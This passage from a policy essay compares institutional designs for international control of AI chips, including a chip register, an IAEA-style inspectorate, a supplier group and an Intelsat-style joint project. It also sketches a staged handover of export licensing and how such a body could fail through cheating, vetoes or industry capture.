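Engineers could agree on how to measure a group of chips, and could improve on TPP by accounting for memory. But setting the limit at 12 million TPP is a judgment about acceptable risk, so governments would want to approve the number, and they would have to keep revising it. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a company could do with 76 H100s in 2028 what takes 760 today.

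A register would record each chip's identifier, owner and location. Anyone can read the root zone, but this register would have to be partly confidential, because companies and armed forces do not want rivals to know where their chips are.

Inspectors could check that the chips are at the locations listed in the register. Finding out what the chips are doing is harder, and would probably require the kind of secure hardware that *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes.

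An appeals panel could decide whether a licensing body had followed its own rules. But if the panel could only recommend a fresh decision, an applicant that won its appeal might still get no chips, just as Namecheap won its arbitration against ICANN without getting price limits restored. Governments would be reluctant to let arbitrators release chips that officials considered dangerous, so compensation is a more realistic remedy.

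### A registry and standards body

The design closest to ICANN would cover only the thresholds and the register.

1. Chip companies, data centre operators, independent engineers and governments agree on how to identify chips and measure their combined power.
2. Chipmakers enter each advanced chip in the register when it leaves the factory.
3. Owners record every sale or move, and report when they link enough chips to pass a threshold.
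4. BIS and other licensing authorities consult the register before deciding on applications.

Governments could begin a handover without giving up any power. They would transfer record-keeping and some technical rule-making but still decide who gets chips.

The weakness of a chip register is that smugglers would not report their sales. A register might have listed chips at Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary when the racks there were empty, and only a visit would have shown that the entry was false.

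### An inspectorate

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that countries do not turn civilian nuclear programmes into weapons programmes. A similar agency for compute could work like this:

1. Each member state declares its data centres above an agreed size.
2. Inspectors compare the declarations with factory records, electricity use and satellite images, then visit the sites.
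3. They report discrepancies to a board of member states.
4. If the board finds a violation, it refers the case to governments that can impose penalties.

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares the IAEA with four other security agreements. The IAEA's board has 35 members. Countries with advanced nuclear technology hold 13 seats, and the full membership elects the other 22 for two-year terms, taking regional balance into account. A compute agency could similarly reserve seats for the supplier states and China, and Malaysia or Brazil could win elected seats.

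The IAEA can establish facts but cannot punish anyone, so it reports violations to the UN Security Council, which may impose sanctions. Belfield's 2025 proposal would give a compute agency a stronger penalty through a "Secure Chips Agreement", under which exporters would refuse advanced chips to any state whose AI regulation the agency had not certified. This would transfer real authority to the agency, since its refusal to certify a state would bind the US government as well as the buyer.

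Companies would resist inspections that exposed their models or chip designs. According to Wasil and colleagues, the United States once rejected a method of verifying the Biological Weapons Convention over concerns about proprietary information. They expect states to accept intrusive checks only in proportion to the danger those states see.

### A supplier group

The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could agree on a common policy but keep their own licensing offices.

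1. The five governments publish one list of controlled chips and machines, with the conditions a buyer must meet.
2. A buyer applies to the government of the country that supplies the goods, as now.
3. That government tells the others if it refuses, so the buyer cannot simply try elsewhere.
4. The group reviews disputed refusals and updates the list on a fixed schedule.

The members would hand no authority to an outside body, but each would lose some freedom to change its policy suddenly. A Malaysian company could read the conditions before building a data centre, which it could not do in the summer of 2026, but it would still have no vote. China would probably direct its objections at five governments instead of one. Taiwan's disputed legal status would make an informal arrangement easier than a treaty.

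The nearest precedent is the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which exporters of arms and sensitive technology coordinate their controls by consensus. Critics accuse Russia, a member, of blocking updates to the control lists. A group limited to the five suppliers would avoid that problem, but it would still need a rule for making decisions when one of them refused to agree.

### How Intelsat moved out of American hands

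The most ambitious design is an enterprise that several states own together. The United States once used such an enterprise, Intelsat, to share a strategic technology it dominated. Intelsat built the first global system of communications satellites.

In 1962 Congress provided for a private company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), to build the satellite system with other countries. Allies had put no substantial pressure on Washington to share it, according to *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. The US government wanted a quick success in the space race and influence in developing countries. An openly American system would have made that influence harder to gain, and other countries had to build ground stations or allow them on their territory.

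The founding governments opened an interim agreement for signature in August 1964. The agreement, printed in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), made Comsat the manager, under a committee whose members voted in proportion to their share of the costs. The United States had 61 percent of the votes, Britain 8.4, and France and West Germany 6.1 each. (Forethought gives the US share as 60.1 percent, but the shares listed in the agreement add up to 100 only if the US share is 61.) New members could together hold no more than 17 percent, so the US share could not fall below about 50.6 percent.

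The United States could block any decision, but on fourteen subjects, including budgets, launches and the type of satellite, it also needed the support of partners with another 12.5 percent of the vote. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 percent between them, so the United States at first needed some European votes. If the committee had not decided within sixty days, the requirement fell to 8.5 percent for some of these subjects. The Europeans could therefore delay a launch but not prevent it if the other three sided with the United States.

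The interim agreement also committed its members to negotiating permanent terms, which they hoped to bring into force by January 1970. The talks opened in 1969. One interviewee told the COMSAT History Project that the organisation had been "very much a creature of the United States" and that the central issue in the talks was whether and how to internationalise it. Japan and Australia proposed the compromise on which the delegates based the final text. The permanent agreement took effect on 12 February 1973, three years late, whereas NTIA gave up its role sixteen years after its original target.

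The United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981) sets out the permanent terms. No member of the new board could cast more than 40 percent of the votes, whatever its share of the traffic. A major decision needed either two-thirds of the votes, from at least four board members, or the support of all but three board members. With 40 percent of the votes, the United States could block any proposal under the first route, but it needed three allies to block one under the second, so it no longer had an absolute veto.

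Comsat stayed on under a six-year contract while the board studied how to replace it. An international director general was to take office by the end of 1976 and supervise Comsat until the contract ended about two years later.

The United States also kept several advantages. Intelsat's headquarters were in Washington, and the agreement did not apply to separate satellites used solely for national security. US arms export rules continued to restrict the military technology that Intelsat could learn about. Keeping military satellites separate from the shared commercial system made the compromise easier. Military and commercial uses would be much harder to separate with AI chips, because the same data centre can serve a bank and an army on the same day.

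### An Intelsat for AI

Forethought's 2025 paper proposes Intelsat as a model for building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most capable people at nearly all economically useful mental work. It argues that a small group of allies could quickly sign interim terms, with weighted votes that leave the United States in the lead, and postpone the harder questions. The paper acknowledges that AGI would have more important military uses than satellites did. But the United States depends more on its allies for chips than it did for satellites, so they could bargain for better terms. The paper argues only that Intelsat should be considered alongside the usual models, not that the world should build AGI this way.

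Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns the idea into a draft treaty, which the author describes as a work in progress. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban the most advanced training runs outside the project and hire one or more companies to do the work. All nine would have access to switches that could shut down the project's data centres, half of which would be in the United States.

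| | Intelsat, 1964 | Intelsat, 1973 | Forethought's proposal, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US share of votes | 61% at first | At most 40% | 52% |
| Major decisions | US votes plus 12.5 points | Two-thirds of votes, or all board members but three | Two-thirds of votes, and two-thirds of the founders |
| Could the others overrule the US? | No | Yes, unless three others sided with it | No |
| Who did the work | Comsat as manager | Comsat for six years, then a permanent management | AI companies under contract |

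This proposal would transfer more authority than any of the other designs, because six of the nine founders would have to approve major decisions such as releasing a model. The United States could still make ordinary decisions alone. Countries outside the project could receive some equity and cheap access to its models if they agreed not to train their own, and those that refused would lose AI-related trade. For Brazil, these terms could be harsher than having to apply to BIS for chips.

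The draft also leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join. But the project would need chips from Taiwan's TSMC, so the agreement would depend heavily on a government that had no say in writing it.

Intelsat worked partly because the United States wanted it to. Interest faded after the Cold War, competitors took much of its business, and its members privatised it in 2001. The United States would need a similarly strong motive to support an AI project, and Forethought thinks this is more likely if US leaders come to expect a sudden leap in AI capabilities.

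### What governments are discussing

The official talks of 2025 and 2026 were mostly about consultation. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance for governments and other parties, and a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess research on AI. The panel's reports may inform policy but not prescribe it. Both bodies deal only with non-military uses, and neither can inspect data centres or license chips.

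China proposed its World AI Cooperation Organisation in July 2025 to coordinate rules and help developing countries benefit from AI. Those aims do not include authority over other countries' chips. The organisation could become a rival forum for writing standards, but joining it would not give Malaysia a say in what BIS decides.

The United States and China also agreed, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. According to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the purpose is to "exchange views" on risks and benefits. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November.

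Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported plans to share testing methods and create a direct alert channel for serious incidents. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump argued at the meeting that rules for AI might slow innovation, while Xi wanted people to keep control of AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

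That agreement is about how armed forces behave and does not affect who may buy chips. Shared testing methods could still be useful groundwork, because inspectors from rival countries would need to agree on what counts as a dangerous model before they could enforce a limit on one.

### A staged handover

The most plausible transfer would start with verification and routine licences. The United States, the four other supplier governments and ten chip-importing countries, including Malaysia, could set up a fifteen-member compute agency and then follow the pattern of the 2016 handover in five stages.

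**Published conditions.** The United States would announce in advance what the agency must achieve. The conditions could require, for example, that inspectors can enter any declared site within three days, that they account for at least 98 percent of the chips they look for, and that no single government or company can suppress a finding. NTIA's principles were much vaguer, and NTIA itself judged the result. In a compute handover, auditors chosen by all the members would measure the agency's performance.

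The handover could include a two-year **parallel run**, in which BIS continues to decide every application while the agency separately decides the same cases. The 90-day parallel run in 2016 had to produce identical files, but two bodies judging customers will sometimes disagree. Suppose they disagree on 30 of 400 applications, including 24 that BIS refused and the agency would have approved. Reviewers would have to find out why. If BIS had secret intelligence about a buyer, the agency needs a way to receive such warnings. If BIS was holding back a licence to gain something in trade talks, the agency may have made the better decision.

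**Stress tests.** The members work through imagined crises on paper, as ICANN's drafters did, and also stage some of them. For example, a government could secretly move registered chips to see whether inspectors notice. Unlike a written test, a live exercise can show whether anyone is willing to use a remedy.

In a **limited transfer**, BIS would create an exception for buyers that the agency has certified. A Malaysian company could then order 1,000 H100s without applying to BIS. It would still have to ask BIS before renting 800 of them to a company from Beijing, because their combined performance, about 12.7 million TPP, is above the present limit. The exception would probably not need a new law, because BIS would keep its legal authority and could rely on the agency's findings.

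**Any member could withdraw** with six months' notice, and the United States could suspend the exception immediately in an emergency if it explained why. Unlike NTIA after 2016, BIS could restore its old role on its own authority. This would make the arrangement safer for Washington but less reliable for Malaysia. Honouring certificates already issued would at least let buyers complete their current projects.

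### If a member cheats

Suppose the Malaysian company secretly passes 50 of its 1,000 chips to a banned customer. An inspector who arrives without warning and looks for 60 randomly chosen chips has about a 96 percent chance of finding at least one missing. If the company has moved only 10 chips, the chance falls to about 46 percent. Repeated visits would raise the chance of detection, and a company that wants to buy more chips next year has a lot to lose if it is caught.

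These figures assume that inspectors know about the site. A secret data centre is a much harder problem, especially if its owner uses chips from a factory outside the agreement. Wasil and colleagues recount that an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's hidden nuclear work in 2002, and that defectors exposed the Soviet Union's biological weapons programme. A compute agency would therefore need protection for whistleblowers and access to governments' intelligence, as well as inspectors.

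The penalty would be a halt to servicing and deliveries of new chips. It would work slowly, because the installed chips would keep running. Members could reduce the damage by delivering large orders in batches, each after a successful inspection.

The United States could also break the rules, for instance by refusing certified buyers to protect an American competitor. The other suppliers could respond by withholding parts or machines, but that would harm their own companies too. Iran's case is discouraging here too. Iran initially kept to the 2015 nuclear agreement after the United States withdrew in 2018, but reduced its compliance as American sanctions intensified.

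### If a veto blocks action

Suppose inspectors report the missing chips, but the government involved persuades others to protect it. If the agency decided by consensus, that government could block any action against it without their help. The New START treaty, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, had a joint commission that worked by consensus. When Russia halted inspections in 2022, the commission could not make it resume them.

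Intelsat's 1973 rule would work better. Under it, a finding could pass with the votes of all members but three, so twelve of the fifteen would be enough, and a cheating government would need three other members to help block it. The United States could not block a finding alone either. Washington might accept this for questions of fact, such as whether chips are missing, but probably not for a decision to supply a military rival.

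A better safeguard would be to make certificates expire every year unless inspectors renew them. Blocking a vote would then not keep chip shipments going. ICANN's history supports this approach, because its community has checked the board more effectively when the board needed the community's consent.

A government could still paralyse the agency by blocking appointments. The United States did this to the World Trade Organization's appeals body, which has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019. The compute agency's inspectors and arbitrators should therefore stay in office until member governments agree on replacements.

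### If chip companies gain control

Nvidia would benefit if the agency raised the limit on renting chips to Chinese companies, because data centres would then buy more chips. Large cloud companies might prefer expensive reporting rules that smaller competitors could not afford. Nvidia and the cloud companies would have better technical information than most governments, and many of the people qualified to inspect chips would have worked for them.

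The members could let companies give evidence but not vote, publish that evidence, and bar senior inspectors from joining a chip company for two years after leaving. The agency should also not depend on a fee for each chip sold, which would give it a financial interest in higher sales. ICANN's reliance on fees from domain companies creates a similar problem.

Even if companies had no vote, Taiwan would protect TSMC's interests, the Netherlands ASML's and the United States Nvidia's. The ten importing countries would want more chips at lower prices. Nearly every member would therefore usually have some reason to favour a higher threshold. To resist that pressure, the members could require a larger majority to loosen a limit than to tighten it.
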